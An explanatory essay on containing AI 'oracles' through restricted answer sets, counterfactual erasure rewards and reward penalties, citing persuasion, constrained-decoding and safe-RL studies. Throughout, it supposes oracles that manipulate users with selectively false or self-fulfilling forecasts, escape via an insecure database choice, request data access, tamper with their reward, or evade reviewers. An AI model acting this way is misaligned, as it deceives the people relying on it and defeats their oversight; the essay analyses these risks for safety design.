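The fifth step is true of strings, but the conclusion also depends on people asking the right questions. A drug company that wants forecasts has no reason to ask for a string bit by bit. Someone who wanted a dangerous program might do so, and could extract a 1,000-byte program with 8,000 questions. So a limit of one bit per answer offers little protection against a determined user with plenty of time, though in that case the user would be misusing the oracle rather than being manipulated by it.

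A better version of the argument leaves out the string. Suppose the company regularly asks yes-or-no questions to settle decisions, such as whether to continue a trial, change a supplier or share records with a hospital. Twenty answers allow 1,048,576 different sequences. The oracle could answer honestly most of the time and lie only where a lie moves the company towards an outcome the oracle favours. It cannot reach every outcome, because the company chooses the questions. But it has some influence over those questions, since the company will base them partly on earlier answers.

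The first step is also open to question, since it is unclear why training would give an oracle a goal of its own. One answer is that the goal of answering accurately is enough to motivate steering, if it covers future questions as well as the present one. More computing power, more data and easier questions would help the oracle answer correctly later, so it would benefit from steering people into providing them.

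People have proposed several defences, and each removes a different part of the argument.

Short episodes remove the long-term goal if training actually produces an oracle that is indifferent to later episodes. Such an oracle has no reason to build up trust in one episode so that it can use it in another.

The company could also write all its questions in advance and read no answers until the oracle has finished. The oracle then cannot use one answer to prompt the next question. However, the company cannot ask follow-up questions, which may be most of the value of having an oracle, and the company will still act on the full set of answers at the end.

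Checking each answer before acting on it would catch most lies. It works best where the answer cannot influence the check, as with the factors of a large number. It fails for self-fulfilling answers, because the company would conclude from the abandoned trial that the oracle had been right.

### Can a single choice matter?

Another online argument is that an oracle can do serious damage with a single binary choice. In the example, somebody asks an oracle for a plan to cure cancer, and the plan needs a database. Two popular products would work equally well, but one has a history of insecure default settings. The oracle chooses that one in every plan it produces and gives true reasons for the choice. The plans contain nothing false or visibly dangerous, and the users approve them after seeing that they agree. Later the database leaks the oracle's code, which lets the oracle out of its box.

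Users could block this route by keeping the oracle's computer off the internet and running the plan on a different machine. A more general reply is that the example gives the oracle much more than one bit of influence. If a constraint leaves only two satisfactory plans, the oracle can choose between them, but they may differ only trivially. It cannot pick the most important decision in the plan and set it as it pleases. In a plan with 1,000 yes-or-no decisions, choosing which one to change takes about 10 bits, and the oracle would have only one.

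That reply is right about long plans in which the constraint is unrelated to what matters, but it is much less reassuring when people ask a direct question. A company that asks "should we continue the trial?" has already identified the important decision and asked the oracle to make it.

### The counterfactual oracle

Limiting the form of an oracle's answers rules some of them out, but any manipulative answer that remains may still earn the highest reward. The counterfactual oracle, Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, instead changes which answer earns the highest reward.

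It works by occasionally hiding the oracle's answer. After the oracle replies, a random device decides whether an erasure event, E, takes place. Usually it does not. The system then shuts the oracle down with a reward of 0, and only afterwards do people read the answer. If an erasure does take place, nobody ever reads the answer. An automated system stores it, waits to see what happens in the world, and scores it. The reward is

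R = I_E S(F, o),

where I_E is 1 if there is an erasure and 0 if there is not, F is the true outcome and o is the oracle's answer. S is a proper scoring rule, one that pays best on average for an honest forecast, as the drug company's −(F − o)² does.

The oracle can earn a score only when nobody reads its answer, so only those cases affect what it should say. In those cases the answer cannot influence the outcome, so E(F | E, o) = E(F | E) for every answer o. The best answer is therefore o = E(F | E), the expected outcome given that nobody reads the answer.

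For the drug company, that answer is 72%. If an erasure happens, the investors see no forecast and the trial goes ahead. In that case a reply of 5%, which would have scored well before, scores −0.65 on average, compared with −0.202 for a reply of 72%. The oracle also no longer gains from being released, because its reward is already 0 by the time anybody could release it.

The design places no limit on length. The company can ask several questions at once, and the oracle's reward for an erasure is then the sum of its scores. The company can also ask for the most likely outcome and its probability. Armstrong and O'Rourke use the fact that any strictly convex function g gives a proper scoring rule, g(o) + (F − o)g′(o). If the oracle names an outcome with probability p and reports p honestly, it earns g(p) on average. An increasing g therefore rewards the oracle for naming the most likely outcome.

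### An experiment with 26 companies

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the idea on a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody saw the prediction, company i made a profit of 26 − i, so profits ranged from 25 down to 0. If people did see it, the company made 70% of its original profit plus 60% of the prediction. A company that would have made 6 made 7.8 after the oracle predicted 6, because 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8.

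The network learned only from cases where its prediction was erased, and its error in those cases fell to zero. Its error stayed above zero when people read the prediction, because profits were then always 30% higher than the network had learned to predict.

For the same company, an ordinary oracle, which is scored on what happens after people read its answer, would predict 10.5, since 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. It would look perfectly accurate, but its prediction would have raised the company's profit by 75%. The counterfactual oracle looks less accurate because it doesn't take its own influence into account.

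The experiment is only an illustration. The experimenters wrote the formula for the predictions' effect, and a network with one layer of 128 hidden units could not have manipulated anybody. The result follows from the reward, and the experiment confirms that ordinary training can produce it.

### What the counterfactual oracle requires

The automated system must be able to score the answer, so the question must concern something it can measure. The events it asks about must also happen even when nobody reads the forecast. If the company cancels its trial whenever it receives no forecast, the oracle will learn to predict cancellations.

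Erasures take time and deprive the company of the hidden answers. If it hides one answer in a hundred, it needs to ask about 100,000 questions to collect 1,000 scored answers, and it can't score any of them until a trial finishes. This is tolerable for predicting tomorrow's share prices, but drug trials take far too long for it to work.

The oracle must have no influence over whether an erasure happens. Under −(F − o)², an erased answer scores at most 0 and an answer that people read scores exactly 0, so an oracle that could prevent erasures would do so. Adding a constant to make the scores positive would instead give it a reason to cause erasures. The scoring system also has to be secure, because an oracle that could tamper with it would not need to predict anything.

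Armstrong and O'Rourke also say that the company must not put the same question to a second oracle after an answer is erased. The first oracle may expect the company to do this, and its best answer would then describe a world where investors read the second oracle's forecast.

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* proposes a version that withholds no answers. The oracle plans as if people will always see a blank screen, but they always see its answer. It therefore has to predict how people behave after a blank screen without ever having observed it. The paper suggests learning from occasions when the oracle answered an unrelated question, because those answers told people as little about the present question as a blank screen would. The accuracy of the forecasts then depends on how closely people's behavior in the two cases matches.

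Even a counterfactual oracle that works perfectly can have bad effects, because the design only removes the reward for choosing an answer for its effects. If a drug really has a 12% chance of success, an accurate answer of "12%" will end the trial, whether or not ending it is a good idea. The design also does nothing about a goal that the system picked up in training and that has little to do with its reward. A company worried about such a goal could combine the two approaches and give a counterfactual oracle only 101 buttons.

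### Experiments with search results

Much of the evidence on how easily permitted answers influence people concerns search engines, which can favour one side of an issue by reordering their results. An oracle that returns a ranked list can do the same. If a rule fixes which ten documents it must return but not their order, the oracle can still choose among 3,628,800 permitted answers, or nearly 22 bits.

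Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson reported this "search engine manipulation effect" in 2015. *The Multiple Platforms Effect (MPE)*, a later paper in the same series, describes the original study as five randomised experiments with 4,556 people in the United States and India, and reports that biased results can shift 20% to 80% of undecided voters. Participants read about the candidates, chose one, used a mock search engine and chose again. Everyone could reach the same web pages, but some people saw the pages favouring one candidate first. In *Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)* (2018), Epstein, Robertson and colleagues replicated the effect with a shift of 39.0%, as part of a project with 3,600 participants from 39 countries.

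Zweig explains in *Watching the watchers* that these percentages exaggerate the effect. They measure the increase in a favoured candidate's supporters relative to their original number, and combine groups that saw rankings for different candidates. In one early experiment, a ranking that favoured candidate A raised her support from 8 people to 22 in a group of 34. A ranking that favoured candidate B raised his support from 23 to 24 in another group of 34. The combined figure is 15 new supporters on top of 31, or 48%, even though the second ranking had almost no effect.

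The Indian experiment was more realistic, because the participants knew the candidates and were about to vote in a real election. Zweig calculates that the rankings there shifted between 2% and 4% of voters. The 20% figure leaves out people who moved away from the favoured candidate, and the 80% figure comes from one of many subgroups. Zweig still accepts that there is an effect, and a few percent could decide a close election.

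The effect extends beyond elections. Epstein and Li (2024), in *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?*, tested 1,137 Americans on artificial intelligence, fracking and the origins of homosexuality, and found shifts of 25.0%, 30.9% and 17.8% on the same kind of measure. For artificial intelligence, the number of people who chose the favoured side rose from 124 to 155 out of 246, a gain of about 13 people in every 100. The experiments excluded anyone with strong views on the topic.

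It is less clear that the order itself changes people's minds. In *This Is Not What We Ordered*, Draws, Tintarev and colleagues (2021) gave 364 people with mild opinions ten search results, five on each side of a debate, and varied only the order. About 70% changed their opinion at least slightly, but the order made no detectable difference to how much they changed it. The data favoured "no effect" over "some effect" by a factor of 8.6. Draws and colleagues suggest that people adopt the majority view among the pages they read. That would explain the earlier results, since few people read all 30 pages and the order determines which ones they reach.

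*Measuring and Addressing Indexical Bias in Information Retrieval* (2024) provides similar evidence. In its experiment, biased rankings predicted a change of opinion only among people who clicked on at least one result. Those people chose to click, so they may differ from the rest in other ways. This suggests that an oracle that ranks documents influences people mainly by deciding what they read. A rule that keeps the list short and balanced would remove much of that influence.

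### Experiments with single answers

A single short answer is closer to what an oracle gives. In *The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)*, Epstein, Lee and colleagues (2022) had Americans ask an imitation of Amazon's voice assistant, Alexa, about two Australian politicians. In one reply, some participants heard that one candidate wanted a stronger relationship with the United States and his opponent wanted more trade with Russia and China. Others heard the same reply with the names swapped.

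After one question and answer, the favoured candidate's support rose by 43.8% among the 142 people who heard a biased reply. If about half of them supported him at first, he gained around 22 supporters in every 100 people. Only 4.9% reported noticing any bias. Support rose by 59.5% after four questions and 65.8% after six, but after six questions 40.7% had noticed the bias.

When the bias was masked by making one of the six answers favour the other candidate, only 7.1% of people noticed a bias, and support still rose by 50.0%. An oracle could presumably steer people in a similar way by mixing honest answers with slanted ones.

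The result shows that a short answer can change a stated preference. It doesn't show that a number could do the same, because the replies were free text with specific claims about both candidates. The participants also knew almost nothing about either politician, had no stake in the election and gave their opinions immediately afterwards. People who consult an oracle about an unfamiliar technical question may be in a similar position, except that they usually have a stake in the answer.

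### Covert persuasion over eight weeks

Repetition might make a small influence larger. In *The “multiple exposure effect” (MEE)*, support for a favoured candidate rose by 14.3% after one set of biased search results and by 22.6% after three. But the field experiment that Yamil Velez, Julian Nikolovski and Joshua Kalla describe in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* suggests that repetition does much less in ordinary use. The covert chatbot moved support for a specific universal basic income proposal by 1 percentage point, too little to distinguish from zero, while a single open conversation moved it by 21 points.

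Part of the reason is that the covert chatbot could mention basic income only when the conversation allowed it. This happened in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people in its group never encountered the subject. When it did come up, the chatbot typically spent 54 words on it, compared with 212 in the open conversation. But rarity doesn't explain everything, because people whose habits gave the chatbot the most opportunities had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as those whose habits gave it the fewest, and their views moved no further.

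Users in the covert group rated the chatbot as slightly more biased than other users did, and were less willing to recommend it or keep using it.

People ask an oracle about the decisions they are making, so it would not have to wait for a chance to raise the subject. A smaller test by Velez and colleagues is therefore more relevant. They paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, and instructed it to be positive about the subject with some people and balanced with others. The positive version moved opinions by 0.168 standard deviations, about five times the effect of the covert campaign, and 0.101 standard deviations of that shift remained three weeks later.

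All of these chatbots wrote free text, and the length of that text seems to matter. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, attribute AI's advantage over human experts to its speed in delivering large amounts of information. In one of their experiments, AI was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for a charity. An oracle with 101 buttons cannot deliver that much information, but the 5% forecast still harms the drug company, because the number alone makes the investors leave.

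## What narrow answers cost in information and accuracy

Restricting an oracle's action space to a fixed list of answers makes it less useful because each answer carries less information, the right answer may be missing from the list, and a language model may reason less well if it has to do its reasoning in the answer format.

### Less information per question

How much accuracy the drug company loses depends on how far it narrows the answer. Under the scoring rule −(F − o)², an oracle that assigns the drug probability p of passing lowers its expected score by (p − o)² if it answers o instead of p. Rounding to a whole percentage moves the answer by at most half a point, which lowers the expected score by at most 0.000025. If the company allows only "yes" (scored as 100%) and "no" (scored as 0%), an oracle that assigns 72% does best by answering "yes", and its expected score falls by 0.0784.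 The company can therefore cut the answer from 64 bits to under 7 with almost no loss of accuracy, but a 1-bit answer leaves it unable to tell a drug with a 51% chance of passing from one with a 99% chance.

The company can recover the lost information by asking more questions. Suppose it has 1,024 compounds and wants to know which is most promising. With yes-or-no answers, the company can ask whether the best compound is among the first 512, then whether it is in the first half of those that remain, and so on. Each answer halves the list, and 1,024 = 2¹⁰, so ten questions leave one compound. But each extra question adds another chance of error. If each answer independently has a 95% chance of being right, all ten are right only about 60% of the time.

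Asking ten questions also loses some of the safety the company gained by narrowing the answers. Ten yes-or-no answers can form 1,024 sequences, so the oracle can steer the company to any compound, just as it could with a single choice. Cleverer questions can't avoid this, because each of the 1,024 compounds the company might end up with must have its own sequence of answers.

Narrow answers do let the company check each one before asking the next question, as Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend. Answers that halve the list are hard to check, because nobody can verify that the best compound is in the first half without testing a great many compounds. Answers about one compound at a time are easier to check, but the search could take about a thousand questions. To save work, the company might test only the compounds that get a "yes", but then it would never notice a false "no".

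### When the right answer is missing

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) prove in *Constrained Decoding* that masking cannot lower the chance of the correct answer if that answer is permitted and the prompt and reasoning stay the same.

The proof is short. Let P(Y) be the unmasked probability of the correct answer Y, which is T tokens long. At step t, the permitted tokens have a total probability Zₜ, and the mask divides the probability of each by Zₜ so that they add up to one. The masked probability of the whole answer is therefore

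P′(Y) = P(Y) / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Z_T).

If the mask permits Y, P′(Y) is at least P(Y), because no Zₜ is greater than 1. P′(Y) is higher than P(Y) if the mask removes any token that the model might have written while producing Y. If the mask does not permit Y, P′(Y) is zero.

Suppose the company asks which dose to test, and 40 mg is correct. The table gives the probability of each reply for a model that chooses in a single step.

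| Reply | No mask | 10, 20 and 40 mg permitted | Only 10 and 20 mg permitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 mg (correct) | 60% | 80% | 0% |
| 20 mg | 10% | 13.3% | 66.7% |
| 10 mg | 5% | 6.7% | 33.3% |
| Anything else | 25% | 0% | 0% |

The mask helps when the list of allowed answers is complete. If the list is incomplete, the oracle gives the wrong answer and appears fairly confident in it, because the mask raises the probability of 20 mg from 10% to 67%.

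The theorem also allows a wrong answer to gain more probability than the right one. Suppose the correct answer is "no", which the oracle would give 40% of the time without a mask. The other 60% of the time it would start with "yes", but two thirds of those answers would continue with "if you give me the patient records", so a plain "yes" has a probability of 20%. A mask that permits only "yes" and "no" removes the condition, so "no" stays at 40% while "yes" rises to 60% and becomes the most likely answer. If the list of permitted answers is short, software can avoid this by calculating and comparing the probabilities of the complete answers.

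Current models don't reliably use a "none of these" option, which is the obvious remedy for an incomplete list. *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA* (Kim and Jung, 2026) removed the correct option from 1,118 multiple-choice mathematics questions. It told nine models to abstain if no option was valid, and that a wrong choice would lose them a point. The models still chose a wrong option in 9.9% to 52.2% of cases. GPT-5 did so in 11.6% and Claude Sonnet 5 in 20.7%, although both had answered more than 96% of the original questions correctly.

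Lack of knowledge doesn't explain most of these errors. Claude Sonnet 5 chose a wrong option in 19.4% of cases when the right one was missing from questions it had always answered correctly with that option present. The wording of the instructions mattered more than the size of the stated penalty. Gemini 3.0 Flash chose wrongly in 31.2% of such cases when the prompt included only the penalty, and in 9.1% when it also included a note that there might be no valid option.

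Models are also less likely to reject a list when its wrong options are plausible. In *When Multiple Choices Are Correct* (2026), models chose "none of the above" for 93% to 100% of lists made up of random wrong options. They chose it for only 7% to 37% of lists on a set of European human rights cases, where the wrong options belonged to the case in question. Models' confidence also gives little warning that the right answer is missing. In *When No Answer Is Correct* (2026), six models answering questions about videos were nearly as confident after the right answer was removed as before.

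This problem arises with menus that people write, such as a list of possible reasons why patients left a trial. The 101 buttons avoid it because every probability is close to one of them.

### Thinking inside the format

A complete list of allowed answers can still hurt accuracy if it keeps the model from reasoning in writing before it answers. A language model does a fixed amount of computation for each token, and it works through longer problems by writing out intermediate steps. A model that may write only "yes" or "no" gets one token, so it can't write out those steps.

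*CRANE* (Banerjee, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) proves that this limits what such a model can solve. One example is deciding whether a route exists between two points in a network of one-way streets. A model that may write enough steps first can solve this for networks of every size, but a model that has to answer at once cannot, unless two classes of problems that researchers believe to be different are the same. This is consistent with the theorem about masking, because that theorem holds the reasoning fixed and here the mask removes it. The limit applies as problems grow, so it doesn't show that a model will fail on any particular question.

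*The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) measured how format requirements affect models' performance in practice. It tested six open-weight models, which anyone can download, and four closed models on competition mathematics, graduate-level science questions, logic puzzles and writing tasks. The models answered freely, then with a prompt asking for JSON, XML, Markdown or LaTeX, and then, where the software allowed it, with the same prompt and a mask that enforced the format. On the reasoning tasks, correct answers counted even if they broke the format.

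In the open-weight models, asking for a format lowered accuracy on the reasoning tasks by about 3.9 percentage points. Adding the mask lowered accuracy by about 1.6 more, even though the mask raised the share of correctly formatted replies from 55.7% to 92.2%. Asking Qwen3-8B for LaTeX also lowered its writing quality score by 13.7 points, and the drop was still 10.1 points when the judge saw only the prose without the markup.

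Much of the damage seems to come from shorter replies. About 71% of the formatted replies were shorter than the free ones, and right answers turned wrong most often where the length had changed most. Designers cannot avoid this damage by imposing a mask without mentioning the format, which Lee and colleagues found produced incoherent text.

Three newer closed models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano, lost nothing on average when they were asked for a format but no mask enforced it. The older GPT-5 nano lost 5.2 points. Claude and Grok still lost nothing with a mask, though only JSON masks were available for them. GPT-5.4 nano did well with JSON masks, but its mathematics score fell by 59.4 points with XML masks and 28.7 with LaTeX masks. It filled the answer field with placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints" instead of doing the calculation. Lee and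 colleagues suggest that its training in structured output covered JSON and did not carry over to other formats.

### Why the experiments seem to disagree

Two other studies from 2026 appear to contradict these results in opposite directions. *Constrained Decoding* tested eleven open models with matched prompts and found that masking maintained or improved accuracy. *The Constraint Tax* (Ray, 2026) found that masking nearly halved the accuracy of small models.

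*Constrained Decoding* and *The Format Tax* differ mainly in how they score a right answer in a broken format. *Constrained Decoding* counts it as wrong. When asked for JSON, Gemma2-9B scored 0% on school mathematics without a mask and 86.7% with one, because the scoring software could read only 0.2% of its unmasked replies. Some of the masks also contained a hint, such as the number of letters in the answer. On one word puzzle, a mask with a hint raised Llama3-8B's score from 53.6% to 71.0%, while a mask on the format alone made no difference. Even so, both papers attribute the loss of accuracy more to the request for a format than to the mask.

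In Ray's results, the mask's measured effect on accuracy depends heavily on the scoring. Three models with under 2 billion parameters answered 1,000 problems each, first with a prompt that asked for JSON and then with a mask that allowed only an answer field. Accuracy fell from 19.7% to 11.0% when correct answers counted in any format, but only from 12.0% to 11.0% when they had to be in a usable format. In arithmetic, the mask lowered accuracy by about 27 points under the first scoring method and raised it by 2 under the second. The mask also left these models no field to reason in.

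In Ray's other main result, a model with 1.5 billion parameters turned 200 meeting requests into calendar entries. It got 91.5% right when it was simply asked for JSON and 48.0% right with a mask. Scoring cannot explain the drop, because every entry was in a valid format both times. Nearly all the new errors were wrong durations, such as 180 minutes for a 30-minute meeting.

This is consistent with the theorem, which concerns one exact string. A calendar entry can be correct with different spacing or field order. A mask that permits only some of the correct versions can lower the total chance of a correct entry, even though it doesn't lower the chance of any version it permits. Ray does not establish whether this happened here. The risk would be smaller with 101 buttons, since there are few ways to write "72".

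The stricter count matters for an oracle that can answer only through buttons, because an answer that doesn't fit the interface never reaches anyone. The more lenient count is better for judging what the company loses by not having a person read free-text answers.

### Reasoning first, formatting afterwards

Models recover most of the lost accuracy if they reason freely and then put only their conclusion into the format. Lee and colleagues tested two ways of doing this with the open-weight models. In the first, the model answered freely and then reformatted its answer in a second pass, which significantly improved accuracy in 42 of 72 combinations of model, task and format and reduced it in 2. In the second, the model reasoned in a private scratchpad before replying, which improved accuracy in 43 combinations but reduced it in 11.

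A single pass can also work if the mask switches on at the right moment. In *Thinking Before Constraining*, Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) let the model write freely until it produces a trigger token, then apply the mask to the final answer. Their first version used an opening brace as one trigger. Braces can also appear in the middle of a calculation, so the mask sometimes cut the reasoning short, which reduced accuracy on school mathematics by more than 30%. Using only the end-of-text marker as the trigger largely solved the problem, and the formatted answer then added only 5 to 20 tokens.

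The drug company's oracle can therefore write pages about the trial before it presses a button. The guarantee still holds if the software deletes those pages and delivers only the number. The reader still receives one of 101 answers, and the number is likely to be more accurate.

If people also read the reasoning, the guarantee is gone, because the request for patient records can appear there. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) tested how explanations affect beliefs. In the study, 1,192 people rated whether statements were true, saw an AI's verdict, and could then revise their ratings. Some people saw only "true" or "false", while others also saw a reason. False verdicts on news headlines changed beliefs more when they came with an explanation, and deceptive explanations were more persuasive than honest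 ones. The researchers had selected the explanations for quality, but GPT-3, which wrote them, is far weaker than current systems.

Deleting the reasoning also loses information that might reveal a mistake or a plan to mislead. A compromise is to show the reasoning only to people who have no say in the decision, or to a program that can return only "suspicious" or "not suspicious". The reasoning could still mislead those people or the program, but a misled program could pass on only one bit. The company would also have to keep the stored reasoning away from the people who fund the trial.

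## The reward penalty: putting a price on disallowed answers

A reward penalty leaves an oracle free to write any answer but makes disallowed answers earn less in training. The adjusted reward for an answer o is

R′(o) = R(o) − λ·d(o).

R is the ordinary reward, such as the drug company's score for accuracy. d(o) is 1 if the detector classifies the answer as disallowed and 0 otherwise. λ (lambda) is the size of the penalty.

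### When breaking the rule pays

Suppose a disallowed answer would earn g more than the best permitted answer if there were no penalty, and the detector catches it with probability p. The penalty then costs the oracle pλ on average, so breaking the rule pays if

g > pλ.

(This assumes that the detector never flags a permitted answer. If it flags the best one with probability q, the average cost of breaking the rule is only (p − q)λ.)

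With p = 0.9 and λ = 10, the average penalty for a disallowed answer is pλ = 9. A disallowed answer that gains 5 points leaves the oracle 4 points worse off on average, so an oracle that maximises reward avoids it. If p drops to 0.1, the average penalty falls to 1 and the same answer leaves the oracle 4 points better off. The designers would have to raise λ to 90 to bring the average penalty back to 9.

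A larger penalty does not deter answers that the detector never catches. If the drug company's detector ignores digits, p is 0 for a reply with extra decimals, so adding them raises the oracle's reward if they improve accuracy even slightly, however large λ is. The condition applies to each answer separately, so a detector that catches 90% of disallowed answers on average offers little protection if the oracle can find the ones it misses.

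### When a penalty matches a hard limit

If the detector is always right and rewards are bounded, a large enough penalty λ gives the oracle the same best policy as a hard limit would. If ordinary rewards lie between r_min and r_max, a disallowed answer earns at most r_max − λ and a permitted answer earns at least r_min. Any λ greater than r_max − r_min therefore makes every disallowed answer earn less than every permitted one. The oracle then does best by choosing the permitted answer with the highest ordinary reward, as it would under a hard limit.

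The company's score, −(F − o)², lies between −1 and 0, so any penalty above 1 is enough. A penalty of 10 would still work on average with a fallible detector, provided the detector caught every kind of disallowed answer more than one time in ten and never flagged permitted ones.

In *VAM*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) use a penalty of this kind to train language models to choose chess moves from a list. They describe a finite penalty as a soft limit that becomes a hard one as the penalty grows to infinity. But if rewards are bounded and the detector is perfect, a large enough finite penalty makes the best policy obey the limit.

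Systems that act over many steps need larger penalties, because the penalty may arrive long after the action that caused it. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) considers a system that gets stuck in an unsafe state within H steps of an unsafe action and then receives −C at every step. If each step of delay multiplies the value of a reward by γ, its argument gives the condition

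C > (r_max − r_min)/γᴴ − r_max.

For rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, C must exceed 1.7 if the delay is 100 steps and about 23,000 if it is 1,000 steps. An oracle that maximizes reward only for the current answer avoids this problem, which is another reason to keep episodes short.

Other researchers have proved related results. *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (2023) shows how to change a reward so that ordinary reinforcement learning, which ignores safety constraints, finds the best safe policy. *ROSARL* (2023) points out that designers often set penalties arbitrarily, and derives the smallest penalty for which an optimal policy minimises the chance of reaching an unsafe state.

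### What the equivalence leaves out

The equivalence fails if an answer could give the oracle control of its reward. An oracle that escaped might cancel its penalty, or write a number far above r_max into the memory where the company stores its reward. The bound on rewards would then no longer hold, and perhaps no λ would be large enough to outweigh the gain.

The company could calculate the penalty before it delivers the answer, but it cannot score the answer's accuracy until after the trial. An oracle might accept a penalty of 10 in the hope of later giving itself a score of 1,000. Training on practice answers that nobody acts on removes this opportunity.

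However, a penalty applied only in training can't guarantee that any given answer will be allowed once the oracle is in use, because nothing then checks the answer or subtracts from the reward. The company is relying on behavior the oracle learned in training, which may not hold for unfamiliar questions.

Even on familiar questions, training usually leaves disallowed answers with some probability. Many training methods, including the one Zhang and colleagues use, can also penalize a model for moving away from its original probabilities. If this deviation penalty has weight β, and permitted and disallowed answers otherwise earn the same reward, the best policy multiplies the original odds of a disallowed answer by e^(−λ/β), where λ is the penalty for a disallowed answer.

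Suppose the oracle originally breaks the rule half the time and λ is ten times β. At the optimum, it breaks the rule about once in 22,000 answers. A company that asked 10,000 questions would still have a 36% chance of getting at least one disallowed answer, compared with zero if the oracle could only choose among the 101 buttons.

### Teaching a rule that nobody can list

The best reason to use a penalty is that it can teach the oracle a rule that nobody can write down as a list of allowed answers. Suppose the drug company wants a short explanation with each forecast, but no advice. It cannot list every explanation that contains no advice, so it cannot give the oracle a button for each one. But its staff can usually recognise advice when they read it, and their verdicts on examples are enough to apply a penalty.

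Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom saw the same advantage in learning from feedback, but warned that it is hard to check what the AI has learned. The company can count how often its oracle gave advice in training, but it can't tell from that count which rule the oracle is following.

The oracle may also avoid answers that nobody penalised. If the staff penalise requests for patient records, laboratory results and hospital names, the oracle might learn three separate prohibitions or a single rule against asking for access. A learner that favours simple explanations may tend towards the general rule. An oracle that learned this rule would also avoid asking for a password, even if no such request came up in training.

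But "avoid whatever the reviewers flag" is also a simple rule that fits the same training examples. An oracle that learned it would ask for access whenever it expected the reviewers to miss the request. The two rules produce different behaviour only where the reviewers make mistakes, so the company might see no difference until after training.

### The nearest unblocked strategy

Penalising particular bad answers may simply divert an oracle to similar ones. *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an entry in the online encyclopedia Arbital, describes how this happens. Option X scores best, but the system's designers dislike it and add a penalty that covers it. The best remaining option may well be X′, which is as similar to X as possible without triggering the penalty.

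The entry imagines an AI whose goal is to make people happy. At first it tells jokes and helps landladies take out the garbage. As it becomes more capable, it plans to give people heroin, and its programmers penalise that. It moves on to cocaine, and then to inventing a drug not on the programmers' list. When they penalise giving people drugs by force, it considers building a separate machine or paying humans to do it, and finally running advertisements to persuade people to take heroin voluntarily.

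After the next penalty, the AI goes back to helping landladies and the problem seems solved. Later, when it is too capable for the programmers to edit, it thinks of altering people's brains so that they produce their own opiates. Good behaviour after a patch is therefore weak evidence that the patch worked, because the AI may not have thought of the next option yet.

According to Arbital, designers should expect this problem under three conditions:

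- The system searches for options that score well, so whatever made X attractive can also make X′ attractive.
- The domain is too rich for the designers to be sure they have described every option similar to X. Tic-tac-toe does not meet this condition, because designers who ban the centre square can check that no other square serves the same purpose.
- The designers have not given the system an exact definition of what they value in that domain. A chess program has an exact definition of winning, so nobody has to keep adding patches to tell it which final positions are good.

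An oracle that writes free text can easily meet all three. Training searches for accurate forecasts, there are many ways to ask for something in English, and the accuracy score doesn't define what counts as interfering in the company's decisions. If the company penalises the words "patient records", the oracle might ask for "trial data". If it penalises all requests, the oracle might remark that forecasts based on trial data tend to be better.

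The entry concludes that an AI should choose from a set of approved options rather than from every conceivable option minus a list of banned ones. In the drug example, that favours the rule "only a whole percentage" over "no requests for records".

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replied on the same page that the concern was basically sensible, but he saw it as a reason to reject a whole approach to building AI. He thought it unlikely that anyone would build a system that maximises something and rules out bad solutions with an ad hoc penalty, because such a design "looks totally doomed". In his view, people who want something they cannot define explicitly need a system that doesn't maximise an explicit definition.

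The entry's author suggested that the underlying disagreement with Christiano was about whether advanced AI systems would maximise anything over a rich set of options. Christiano might say they would not, and point to "approval agents", which choose actions a person would approve of. The author expected such agents to maximise too, once somebody worked out the details of their design.

Christiano's reply suggests an improvement, though it does not fix the penalty in the formula above, which is subtracted from an explicit reward. The company could instead train the oracle on people's overall judgement of each answer, so that an unwelcome request lowers the score even if nobody has banned its exact wording. The oracle's behaviour would then depend on how reliable those judgements remain when training favours answers that please the judges.

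### Do hard limits and filters have the same problem?

A hard limit has the same problem if its rule has a gap. If a penalty is large enough and its detector is perfect, the best answer is the same as under a hard limit that enforces the same rule. If that rule permits X′, and X′ scores best among the permitted answers, the oracle will choose X′ in both cases.

An early example comes from Eurisko, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat that designed fleets for a naval wargame. The rules required each fleet to keep some ships away from battle as fuel tenders. Eurisko's fleet used warships as tenders, so moderately damaged ships at the front could swap places with fresh ones at the back. For 1982, the organisers made swapping slower by changing which moves the game allowed rather than by subtracting points, but the changes created more loopholes than they closed. One involved a ship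 that sank itself when damaged so that it would not slow the fleet.

A short closed list is better protected because it may contain nothing similar to the banned answer. For example, none of the 101 percentages resembles a request for patient records. But if the company is trying to prevent an effect, a permitted answer may still cause it, as the 5% forecast does when it drives the investors away.

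A filter leads the oracle to give different answers only if some process searches for answers that pass. If the company adds a filter after training and allows one attempt per question, the oracle may write the same request for records as before, and the filter will block it. The search resumes if the system draws new answers after each rejection or trains the oracle on which answers passed.

### Masks and penalties in a strategy game

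Huang and Ontañón instead compared how well a system learns with masks and with penalties. Their agents played a simplified real-time strategy game of up to 200 steps, earning one point for harvesting a resource and another for bringing it back to base.

At each step, the agent chose a square on the map and gave an order to the unit there. Usually only two squares held a unit it could command. An agent choosing at random would pick one of them one time in eight on the smallest map and one time in 288 on the largest. The mask limited the agent to valid units and valid attack targets, but the agent could still get other details of an order wrong. Other agents had no mask and received a penalty of 0, 0.01, 0.1 or 1 for each invalid move.

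The table gives the average return (points per game) at the end of training, over four runs. The last column is for agents that trained with a mask and then played without it.

| Map | Mask | Penalty 0 | Penalty 0.01 | Penalty 0.1 | Penalty 1 | Mask removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 40 | 30.25 | 40 | 30 | 0 | 33.53 |
| 10 × 10 | 40 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 25.93 |
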